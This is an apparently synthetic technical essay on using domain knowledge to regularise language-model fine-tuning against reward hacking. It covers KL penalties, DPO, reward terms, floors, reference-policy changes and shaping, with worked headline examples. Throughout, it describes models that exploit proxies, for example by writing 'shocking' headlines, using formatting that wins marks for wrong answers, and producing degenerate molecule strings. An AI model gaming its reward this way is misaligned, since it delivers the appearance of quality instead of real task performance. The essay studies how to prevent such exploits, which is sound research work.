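# Domain Knowledge as a Regulariser Against Reward Hacking in Language Model Fine-Tuning

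## What is reward hacking in fine-tuning, and what does regularisation do about it?

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a model's measured score without improving the performance the score is meant to measure, or while making that performance worse. It affects language models because developers often fine-tune them to increase a reward, a number that only approximates what the developers want. A model may then learn exploits, which are tricks such as filling headlines with the word "shocking" when it is trained on clicks, or using formatting that earns marks for wrong answers when it is trained on a judge's marks.

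A regulariser is anything added to training that makes some solutions less likely than they would be under the training signal alone. The usual regulariser against reward hacking keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. Another approach is to add domain knowledge, such as a database of medical facts or tested hypotheses about why people read an article, in the hope that the model will score well by doing the task well.

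### True reward and proxy reward

Fine-tuning comes late in the training of a language model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes the usual order. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, then train it on curated pairs of instructions and answers, and then adjust it using feedback. In the feedback stage, the model writes a response to a prompt and receives a score, usually only when the response is complete. Training makes the kinds of response that scored highly more likely. Researchers call the model in this role a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. The reference policy is the model as it was before this round of training.

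The true reward is what the designers want from a response, such as a headline that interests readers and accurately reflects the article, or a proof without gaps. It is usually too expensive or too vague to measure at every training step. Training therefore maximises a proxy reward, which a machine can compute millions of times.

One common proxy is a learned reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the network learns a score r under the Bradley–Terry model of preference. In that model, the probability that response y beats response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). If the scores are equal, each response wins half the time, and if y scores 2 higher, it wins 88 per cent of the time. The scores can be no better than the judgements they are learned from, and annotators often disagree.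 *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two well-known projects in which annotators agreed on 68 and 72 per cent of comparisons. The network also learns to reward features that happened to accompany the preferred responses, whether or not the annotators cared about them.

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO doesn't remove accidental patterns from the pairs, and these can be worse when the data come from past user behaviour, because many things besides quality affect what people choose. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) used records from the question-and-answer network StackExchange and the publisher Upworthy. Models fine-tuned on those records learned spurious correlations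 and needed stronger regularisation, and the best strength generally rose with model size.

Automatic checks cover only what their designers wrote into them, so they are less safe than they look. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution will accept a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, and code can pass a set of tests but fail elsewhere. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that rewards for mathematics often add a term for correct format to the term for correctness, so a model can earn part of the reward without solving the problem.

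When no simple rule can grade a response, developers use another language model as the judge. Yang and colleagues note that such judges tend to favour longer answers and answers in a particular position. In one run by Ackermann and colleagues, a model with half a billion parameters was trained on school mathematics problems, with a model three times its size as the judge. The true reward collapsed even though the judge had access to the correct answers. Both models were tiny by current standards, so the run shows that this failure can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

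### What counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a proxy reward and a true reward are hackable relative to a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the attic at 1 and the other two rooms at 2. This reversal makes the proxy and the owner's true reward a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no two possible plans are reversed in this way. Both proxies omit something the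 owner wants, and finding out which omission is harmless requires a calculation.

Language models choose their responses at random according to probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that work this way, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, where it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or where one of the two rewards is constant. Expected reward is an average weighted by the probabilities, so it is linear in them. When two linear functions point in different directions, some change to the probabilities increases one and decreases the other. That change can be as small as we like, so no rule that merely keeps changes small can make a proxy unhackable.

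This standard is strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable if a harmful step exists, whether or not training would take it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that it rules out nearly every proxy in practical use, and that a usable definition should separate a reasonable proxy that failed under optimisation from a score that was never related to the goal. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward across the behaviour of a base policy. Average vehicle speed qualifies as a proxy for short commutes, because the two are correlated in ordinary human driving. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy already achieved. This test is more practical for fine-tuning, because the reference policy can serve as the base policy, both for judging the proxy and for setting the level of true reward that the trained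 model must not fall below.

### The true reward rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the damage from reward hacking builds up. Tracking the true reward through training would have taken an enormous number of human labels, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, then optimised language models against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

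The gold score climbed at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The name for this is overoptimisation. To locate the turn they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities p have moved from the reference policy's probabilities q:

KL(p ‖ q) = the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over responses y that the trained model writes

With d for the square root of this quantity, the gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

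best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each set-up. The second curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero gain at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their decline started later and was gentler. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at n = 60,000.

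Two mechanisms shape these curves. Part of any high proxy score is luck, so selecting for high scores selects partly for noise. Under simple assumptions about the noise, this makes true quality rise more slowly than the proxy score suggests, but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

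The gold model is also a stand-in. Human labels can miss what the labellers intended, and the experiment leaves out this second gap, so its curves probably make the problem look less severe than it is in practice.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and the error was half that of a quadratic fit. Smaller models relied more on length. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that correcting one known flaw in a proxy may not be enough to fix it.

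More preference data helps, though slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves in a simplified model that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(K, log M), where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. When K is much larger than log M, the extra divergence adds no gain and risks overoptimisation. The paper's experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gain, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy model. Returns are small under either formula, and a 500-fold increase in data raises √log M by about 40 per cent. The theorem's limit applies only when comparisons are the sole source of information about the true reward.

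### The KL penalty

The standard defence puts a price on distance. Instead of the proxy reward r alone, training maximises

expected r(y) − β · KL(p ‖ q)

where beta (β) sets the strength of the pull towards the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Variety would suffer even under a perfect reward, as Korbak and colleagues explain, because a model that maximises reward and nothing else ends up giving all its probability to the single best-scoring response.

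The penalised objective has an exact solution:

p(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we call the right-hand side p₀(y) and substitute it into the objective, the objective becomes β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p₀). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is never positive and reaches zero exactly when p equals p₀, so p₀ is the best policy.

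The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by 1.6 at a beta of 2 and by 55 at a beta of 0.25. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. On that reading, a misleading reward is misleading evidence, and beta sets how much weight it gets.

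DPO aims at the same solution by another road. Rearranged, the formula expresses the reward through the policy: r(y) = β·log(p(y)/q(y)) + β·log Z. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the awkward constant Z cancels. For a pair in which response w won and response l lost, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β·log(p(w)/q(w)) − β·log(p(l)/q(l)) )

averaged over all pairs. Training lowers the loss by making w more likely and l less likely, relative to the reference policy. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the pairs are plentiful enough, the minimum is the exponential solution above, with r now the reward implicit in the preferences. A bias in the preferences therefore ends up in the policy just as a bias in a reward model does.

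Evidence on how well the penalty works is mixed. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty made the model stop sooner, much as ending the run early would have. They warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. Ackermann and colleagues report that the penalty slows training and that some recent teams have dropped it for rule-based rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues, however, prove that regularisation towards a base policy can guarantee an improvement in true reward, and that less regularisation is needed when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward. Their theory supports using a measure of distance other than KL.

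### Three headlines

An example with invented numbers shows how the penalty helps and where it falls short. Suppose a model can write one of three headlines for an article. A is plain, B is specific and intriguing, and C calls the story "shocking". The reference policy writes them with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Their proxy rewards, based on clicks, are 0, 1 and 2. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, with C's negative because readers who click on it feel cheated.

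At a beta of 1, the solution multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.60, 0.95 and 0.37. Dividing these by their sum, 1.92, gives 0.31, 0.50 and 0.19. The other rows of the table come from the same calculation.

| | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |
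| Beta 2 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Beta 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Beta 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 1.36 | −0.02 | 0.94 |
| Beta 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.88 | −0.77 | 2.39 |

The proxy reward keeps rising down the table, while the true reward rises a little and then falls, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues measured. Clicks are a reasonable proxy here by the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues, since they correlate with the true reward at about 0.35 under the reference policy. But the trained model still does worse than the untrained one once beta drops below about 0.98. DPO would do no better. With these proxy rewards, readers pick C over B in 73 per cent of comparisons, and at the same beta DPO tends toward the policy in the same row of the table.

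Tuning beta carefully helps very little. The best value, near 1.8, gives a true reward of only 0.34, and the model doesn't write B much more than half the time at any beta. It could do far better with a similar divergence from the reference policy. The run at beta 0.5 has a KL divergence of 0.94 and a true reward of −0.02, whereas a model that always wrote B would have a divergence of 1.05 and a true reward of 1. A KL penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference policy but contains no information about which changes would improve the true reward. It holds C down only because the reference policy seldom wrote C, and it would offer no such protection if the reference policy already often used "shocking".

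Something similar has happened in practice. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, a study of models fine-tuned on A/B tests (experiments that show different versions of a headline to different readers), standard fine-tuning raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7 to 43.7 per cent.

### What counts as external domain knowledge

The example lacks a reason to prefer B to C. External domain knowledge can supply one. It consists of claims about the task that are stated separately from the proxy reward and that a person can check. The claims may come from experts, published research, databases or hypotheses that have survived a test. *From What Works to Why It Works* collects validated hypotheses about why content engages readers, such as curiosity gaps and details relevant to the audience, in a text it calls a knowledge block. Other examples are a database entry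 that links a drug to the disease it treats and a physician's written criterion for a safe answer. Fine-tuning can use such claims in the model's input text, its training examples or the reward.

The requirement that the claim be distinct from the proxy excludes some claims that may be true and easy to check. For example, "Headlines with the word 'shocking' get more clicks" only restates the proxy and would push the model further towards C. "Readers resent headlines that the article does not support" is about the readers, and it distinguishes B from C.

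The same definition excludes additional preference pairs, a larger reward model and a stricter KL penalty, though these may be useful. It also excludes facts the model learned in pretraining, because nobody has stated them for the task or checked them.

Whether an addition to the reward counts as domain knowledge can depend on why it was chosen. Developers often add terms for length, format or style, which is known as reward shaping, and Yang and colleagues describe this as a way to bring prior knowledge into training. A length limit is an ordinary regulariser if developers picked it because outputs looked too long, but it is domain knowledge if it rests on evidence that patients stop reading after a page. Either way, the limit becomes part of the score that training maximises, and Yang and colleagues warn that every added term gives the model one more thing to exploit.

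## By what routes can domain knowledge enter fine-tuning?

Developers can bring domain knowledge into fine-tuning in four ways. They can put it in the text the model reads, add it to the reward, require the model's responses to meet a minimum average level of agreement with it, or use it to choose the training data or the reference policy. Each of these changes a different part of the KL-penalised objective. Without added knowledge, the best policy under that objective is p(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where r is the proxy reward, q is the reference policy, β is the strength of the KL penalty and Z is the normalising constant.

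### The four routes

The simplest route is to put the knowledge in the prompt. Developers write it down as a text K, the knowledge block, and the model reads K together with the ordinary prompt x during fine-tuning. If the reference policy reads K as well, the best policy becomes

p(y | x, K) = q(y | x, K) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where the upright bar means "given". The reward is the same as before. K has an effect only because the reference policy writes different responses after reading it, so a text that the untrained model ignores or misunderstands does nothing to the solution. *From What Works to Why It Works* takes this route with its headline writer. Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025), in *Why it Works*, compare hypotheses of this kind to constraints drawn from theory.

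If the trained model reads K but the reference policy does not, the penalty still pulls towards q(y | x), so the best policy is the same as it would be without K. The text might still help training reach that policy, or change how the model handles unfamiliar prompts.

Another route turns the knowledge into a score g(y), which is high for responses that agree with it. Developers add this score to the proxy reward with a weight lambda (λ), and training maximises

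expected [r(y) + λ · g(y)] − β · KL(p ‖ q)

The score could be the number of a physician's criteria that an answer meets, or −1 for a headline containing "shocking" and 0 for any other. A reward term works even if the model doesn't understand the reason behind it. However, g is now a second proxy, and the model may learn to exploit it. Someone also has to choose lambda. If lambda is too small, the original proxy outweighs the knowledge, and if it is too large, the model writes responses that satisfy g but have little other use.

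A floor spares developers that choice. They decide what average score c they will accept, and training solves

maximise expected r(y) − β · KL(p ‖ q), subject to expected g(y) ≥ c

The usual method puts a price on falling short. It maximises

expected r(y) − β · KL(p ‖ q) + λ · (expected g(y) − c)

and adjusts lambda, which in this role has the name Lagrange multiplier, after every step:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (c − expected g(y)))

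Here η is a small step size. Lambda rises while the average score is below the floor and falls while it is above. Once lambda settles, either the average equals the floor, or lambda is zero and the model would have met the floor anyway. For any fixed lambda, the constant c doesn't affect which policy is best, and dropping it leaves the objective with a reward term. Setting a floor is therefore a way to find lambda. Yang and colleagues' LEASH method does this for length, increasing the penalty when responses exceed a target length and reducing it when they are shorter.

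Once the average of g reaches c, raising g further brings no benefit, so training puts less pressure on the model to exploit flaws in the score. However, the floor constrains only the average, so a medical model could meet a safety floor by answering routine questions very cautiously while giving dangerous answers to hard ones.

The remaining route is to let the knowledge decide what the model learns from. Suppose developers have a collection of example responses in which y appears with frequency d(y), and they weight each example by w(y) according to how well it fits the knowledge. A model fitted to the weighted examples approaches

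q_K(y) = d(y) · w(y) / Z

where a weight of 0 deletes the example altogether. Developers can then use this model as the reference policy, and the best policy is q_K(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

If developers select preference pairs instead of examples, they change the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that headline C beats headline B are exp(r(C) − r(B)). Keeping only a fraction k of the pairs that C won, whichever headline it beat, multiplies those odds by k. This is the same as adding log k to C's reward, so keeping only 13.5 per cent of C's wins lowers its reward by 2. This is convenient for DPO, which has no separate reward model to edit.

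The reference policy doesn't have to stay fixed. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference model as a refiner, which reads each response from the trained model and returns a minimally corrected version for the trained model to learn from. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the reward kept rising under the refiner, whereas it levelled off under an ordinary KL penalty and collapsed without any constraint. The refiner's instructions could contain domain knowledge, but the method currently keeps a correction only if it earns a higher reward than the original response. If a model were trained on clicks, this filter would discard any correction that lost clicks by removing "shocking". The method therefore guards against incoherent text, which the reward already penalises, but not against exploits that raise the reward.

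### A reward term is also a prior

These routes have more in common than their formulas suggest. The best policy with a reward term is

p(y) = q(y) · exp((r(y) + λ · g(y))/β) / Z

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so we can regroup this as

p(y) = [q(y) · exp(λ · g(y)/β)] · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

If we divide the part in square brackets by its own total, Z_K, it becomes a policy in its own right:

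q_K(y) = q(y) · exp(λ · g(y)/β) / Z_K

Training on the reward r + λ · g with the reference policy q therefore leads to the same place as training on r alone with the reference policy q_K. The match isn't limited to the best policy. If we write out the penalty with q_K in it, we get, for every policy p,

expected r(y) − β · KL(p ‖ q_K) = expected [r(y) + λ · g(y)] − β · KL(p ‖ q) − β · log Z_K

The last term does not depend on p, so the two objectives rank all policies identically.

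In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation of fine-tuning, domain knowledge can enter as part of either the prior or the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof for whole sequences of an agent's states, traces the mathematics behind this interpretation to earlier work that treats control as an inference problem.

Conversely, replacing the reference q with another reference q_K has the same effect as adding β · log(q_K(y)/q(y)) to the reward. A knowledge block K in the reference model's prompt therefore gives every response an implied score, equal to β times the change in the response's log probability from adding K to the prompt.

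Both conversions contain beta, so the two routes behave differently when developers lower beta to optimise the reward harder. If the knowledge enters as a fixed reward term, the equivalent prior, exp(λ · g/β), becomes more extreme, and the knowledge keeps the same strength relative to the proxy reward. If it enters as a fixed prior, the equivalent reward shrinks in proportion to beta while the proxy reward stays the same size, so the knowledge has less influence under heavy optimisation.

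A prior of exactly zero is the exception. No finite reward can raise a probability of zero, so this prior works as a ban at any beta. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never swear. The designers set the reference probability of every response that contains a curse to 0, then rescale the others to add up to 1.

The equivalence applies to the target of training, not to whether training reaches it. Korbak and colleagues separate these questions because a target can be wrong, and training can also miss a correct one. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from responses it generates. A model that starts as q_K generates responses that fit the knowledge from the first step. A model that starts as q, with g added to the reward, must generate such responses before g can reinforce them, which may take a long time if they are rare.

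### The three headlines again

The three-headline example shows how much these differences can matter. The reference policy writes the plain headline A with probability 0.60, the specific and intriguing B with probability 0.35, and the "shocking" C with probability 0.05. The proxy rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1.

Suppose first that K is sound and consists of the claim that readers respond to specific details and resent headlines the article does not support. Given K, the reference policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. At a beta of 0.5, the solution multiplies these by 1, 7.39 and 54.6, which gives 0.30, 5.10 and 0.55. Dividing by the sum gives B a probability of 86 per cent and C 9 per cent, and the true reward is 0.77.

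Now suppose that K contains the mistaken claim that strong emotion draws readers in, and the probabilities become 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The table gives the expected true reward for both versions of K and for a reward term that subtracts 2 from the score of C. All the numbers are invented.

| | No knowledge | Sound K | Mistaken K | Penalty of 2 on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
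| Beta 2 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Beta 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| Beta 0.5 | −0.02 | 0.77 | −0.48 | 0.78 |
| Beta 0.25 | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.91 | 0.96 |

The sound K helps at every beta shown, but even with it the true reward falls to 0.12 at a beta of 0.25. In this example the true reward is the probability of B minus the probability of C, so it turns negative when C overtakes B. The sound K delays this exploit but doesn't remove it, since C still overtakes B below a beta of about 0.24, compared with about 0.51 without K. In reward terms, K gives B an advantage over C of 2.29 times beta, which falls from 1.14 at a beta of 0.5 to 0.57 at 0.25, while C's lead in clicks stays at 1.

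The mistaken K lowers the true reward at a beta of 0.5 to −0.48, from −0.02 with no knowledge, and C overtakes B once beta drops below about 1.09. A developer who compared average quality before training would miss the problem, because the true reward at that stage is 0.30 with or without the mistaken K, which made B and C more common by the same amount. The harm appears only once optimisation acts on C, which is now four times as common as it was.

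The penalty on C works differently from either. It lowers C's total score to 0, so B scores highest whatever beta is, and harder optimisation now improves the true reward. The penalty must exceed 1 because C leads B by 1 in the proxy. A penalty of 0.5 would only delay the point at which C takes over. With a floor, a suitable size would be set automatically. If the developers required that C make up no more than 2 per cent of headlines, lambda would settle at about 1.48 at a beta of 0.25, and the true reward would be 0.93.

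The penalty worked because the developers had thought of C. Suppose some of the headlines counted under A are really another exploit, D, which promises a revelation the article doesn't contain. A's 0.60 splits into 0.55 for A and 0.05 for D, and D has a proxy reward of 2. With the penalty on C still in place, D takes 88 per cent of the probability at a beta of 0.25, the same share C had before the penalty. If D's true reward is −1, like C's, the expected true reward returns to −0.77.

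A general claim might work better here than a list of banned tricks. If the model applies the claim about unsupported headlines to D as well as to C, its probabilities after reading K might be 0.29 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.01 each for C and D. At a beta of 0.5, the true reward is then 0.62, compared with −0.03 for the penalty on C alone. The breadth comes from the claim itself, not from putting it in a prompt, so developers could also have a judge model check whether the article supports each headline and use its verdict as g. This would lower the scores of both C and D and would still work at a small beta, provided the trained model didn't find headlines that fool the judge.

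### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used reward terms to guide agents whose real reward comes late, but some of these terms caused unwanted behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

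Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what kind of bonus avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising that state is. A move from s to a new state s′ then earns the bonus

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Lecture slides on the paper by Klassen (2016) show the difference in a small example without discounting. Each move costs 1, and the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A step forward is then worth 2 and a step back −1, so the agent gains 1 by going forward and back, and it can do so for ever. With potentials that rise by 3 at each step towards the goal, the step back loses the 3 that the step forward earned. Going round in a circle costs 2, just as it did before the designer added anything.

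Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based bonus never changes which policies are best. The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting the potential Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the problem with the bonus F added. The bonus therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. They also showed that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve the best policies unless we know more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

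In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, each new token is an action, and developers nearly always set γ to 1. Summing the bonuses over a response cancels the intermediate potentials and leaves the final potential minus the potential of the prompt, Φ(x). The theorem requires the final potential to be zero, so every response to a given prompt receives the same total bonus, −Φ(x), regardless of quality. This constant is absorbed into Z, so the KL-penalised solution does not change either. At a beta of 0.25, C still receives 88 per cent of the probability.

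If the final potential varies with the response, the total bonus is Φ(y) − Φ(x). This is an ordinary reward term with g equal to Φ, and it can change the best policy for better or worse. Many additions that developers call shaping are of this kind. Yang and colleagues describe shaping as a way to guide a model without substantially altering the optimal policy, but the bonuses they list for length, format and style generally do alter it, because they differ between finished responses.

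Potential-based shaping is useful because it can speed up learning. It has the same effect as using Φ as the learner's initial estimate of each state's value. Klassen points out that if Φ equalled the best attainable value in every state, there would be almost nothing left to learn. Ng and colleagues tested a rougher estimate on a grid where an agent had to travel between opposite corners and each attempted move succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Their potential was minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8. Potentials of this kind cut learning time substantially, but according to an online textbook from the University of Queensland, a potential can also slow learning.

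Domain knowledge could supply such a potential for long tasks. For example, a mathematician's sense of which half-finished proofs look promising could guide a model that otherwise receives a score only at the end. This would be useful if the final score were sound. If an exploit is already optimal under that score, the theorem guarantees that it will remain optimal, and good shaping may lead the model to it sooner. A run that stops early could still end at a better policy than it would have without shaping, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

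### Two older versions of the idea

Researchers were reweighting a model's probabilities with domain knowledge well before anyone fine-tuned large language models. In *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) studied models that learn hidden structure, such as parts of speech, from unlabelled text. These models are trained to make the observed text as probable as possible. Ganchev and colleagues observed that such a model may use its hidden labels to explain common but irrelevant correlations instead of the nouns and verbs its designers had in mind. This closely resembles reward hacking, with the probability of the text as the proxy.

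Their remedy was to state what the labels should look like. In their running example, every sentence should contain at least one noun and one verb. They wrote such knowledge as features φ of a labelling Y of the text X, with limits b on the average value of each feature, and looked for the distribution within those limits that was closest in KL divergence to the model's own. The solution is

q*(Y) = p(Y | X) · exp(−λ · φ(X, Y)) / Z

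with one Lagrange multiplier for each limit. Apart from the sign, this is the formula for q_K with a beta of 1. Training alternates between calculating q* and refitting the model to it.

The limits apply to averages, so a labelling with no verb can keep some probability. A strict rule would have required the model to track at every word whether the sentence already had a verb, which would have broken the simple structure that made the calculation fast. Ganchev and colleagues cautioned that a model that satisfies the limits on its training text may not satisfy them on new text. In some of their experiments, applying the correction again at prediction time improved the results. The same caution applies to a floor in fine-tuning, since training enforces it only on the training prompts.

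Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, came closer to present practice by combining expert rules with a KL penalty. They trained a small recurrent network to predict the next note in melodies taken from 30,000 songs. It learned to wander and to repeat itself. They then froze a copy as the reference policy and trained the network further to maximise

expected r(y)/c − KL(p ‖ q)

where r scored each melody against rules adapted from a textbook on composition. Multiplying through by c gives the familiar objective, with c in the place of beta. The rules asked the network to stay in key, begin on the home note, resolve large leaps and repeat short motifs, among other things. Jaques and colleagues did not claim that the rules were complete. They relied on the reference policy to retain whatever the rules left out, and on the rules to correct what the network had picked up badly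 from the data.

Jaques and colleagues tried three training algorithms. With the two that worked best, the share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63 per cent to almost zero, and the share belonging to a motif rose from 6 to about 75 per cent. Listeners who compared pairs of melodies preferred those from all three algorithms to those of the original network. But the share of melodies with a single highest note, which the rules also rewarded, fell from 65 per cent to between 56 and 59 per cent. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to the weights, because the penalty for a repeated note was 100 and the reward for a unique highest or lowest note was 3. The discount factor of 0.5 may also have contributed, because the reward for a unique note came only at the end of the melody and so had almost no effect on the choice of early notes.

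Their other experiment ran into reward hacking. The network wrote molecules as strings of characters, and the reward combined chemical validity with standard measures of drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. The network learned to score well by writing the single letter N repeatedly, or a long chain of carbon atoms, which scores unrealistically high on one of the measures. Jaques and colleagues added penalties for strings shorter than any in the training data and for longer runs of carbon than any in it. The share of valid molecules then rose from 30 to 36 per cent, and ease of synthesis improved. But a broader measure of drug-likeness, which was also part of the reward, fell from 0.68 to 0.42, because the network now favoured simple molecules with a lot of carbon. Simple strings are more likely to be valid and score well on the other measures. Carbon was also already very common in the reference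 network's output, so the KL penalty did little to discourage it.

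## Where does the knowledge come from, and how is it tested before training?

Domain knowledge for fine-tuning can come from published research, practitioners' judgement, small sets of expert-labelled examples, or hypotheses that a language model proposes from data. Developers need to test this knowledge before training because a false claim can do more harm than no claim, as the mistaken text about strong emotion did in the three-headline example.

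Published research offers evidence for general claims, but usually from another setting. Practitioners know the setting, though they may never have tested their beliefs about it. Expert labels, such as a senior doctor's choice between two answers, come closest to the true reward. They are expensive, and they don't include the expert's reasons, which someone has to work out before adding them to a prompt or a rubric. A language model can cheaply propose hypotheses from whatever data the developers have, but if those data are clicks, some of the hypotheses will describe exploits.

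### Testing theories on headlines

Headlines are a good place to test existing knowledge because Upworthy ran thousands of A/B tests on them and counted the clicks on each version. The Upworthy Research Archive holds these tests from early 2013 to April 2015. Its curators randomly split them into an exploratory set of 4,873 tests and a confirmatory set of 22,743, which they reserved for researchers whose analysis plans had passed peer review. Someone who tries hundreds of patterns on one set of data will find a few that fit by luck, which researchers can catch by testing them on the second set. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, by Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, draws on both earlier literature and the exploratory data. It is a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the study's plan before there were any results.

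Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, used the Upworthy experiments to test many academic theories. They linked each theory to headline features that text-analysis software can measure, asked people to judge whether the measurements captured the intended concepts, and then tested which concepts affected clicks.

A preliminary draft by Banerjee and Urminsky (2021) explains where the predictions came from. For example, research on curiosity predicts that people will click on the headline "This is what happened when he said sorry!" to find out what "this" is and who "he" is. But other research suggests that people avoid information they expect to be unpleasant and that vague messages seem less credible. Research on plain language is also divided. Short, familiar words are easier to process and usually make a better impression, but unfamiliar words are more distinctive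 and easier to remember.

In the published results, the features affected how well headlines performed, but neither the research nor industry advice always predicted the direction of the effect. A theory may therefore be a better guide to which features matter than to whether a writer should use more or less of them. Developers who copied such advice into a knowledge block without testing it could steer the model towards worse headlines.

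Having the experiments does not necessarily make practitioners' advice the safer of the two. Banerjee and Urminsky note in their draft that firms tended to use experiments to pick a winner for one article at a time, and that there was little evidence that firms used them to discover general principles. Sara Critchfield, Upworthy's editorial director, said that how to make something go viral was a question for God rather than for her.

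A claim that passes a test in one domain may not hold in another. In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross (2024) combined language models, machine learning and psychology experiments to generate hypotheses from more than 60,000 headlines. They checked some of these against 1,600 other A/B tests and more than 5,000 social media posts. Describing physical reactions increased engagement, and focusing on positive aspects of human behaviour reduced it. Mentioning multimedia, such as GIFs or videos, significantly increased engagement in one domain but significantly reduced it in another. Developers who include "mention the video" in a knowledge block therefore need to specify where it works and test it on the kind of text the model will write.

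The tests can also be faulty. In June 2024, the archive's curators reported systematic problems with the random assignment of visitors in 22 per cent of the Upworthy tests. They checked with the researchers behind six peer-reviewed studies and found no material effect on earlier findings, but they now discourage using tests run between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014 to confirm hypotheses.

### Letting a language model propose the hypotheses

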